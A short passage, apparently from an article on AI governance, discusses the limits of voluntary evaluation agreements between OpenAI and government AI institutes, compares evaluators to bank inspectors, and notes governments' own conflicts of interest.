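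CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, however, were working with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, so the company could still refuse them access. Legislators could give the evaluators a right of entry, which would make them much more like bank inspectors. But a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, conducted after the financial crisis, found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw, even though the banks had not chosen them.

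Governments also have their own interests. A government that wants its companies to win a technological race, or that buys their models for its armed forces, may not welcome a report that would delay a release. It may also classify the findings, which would leave the public knowing less about them than about METR's.
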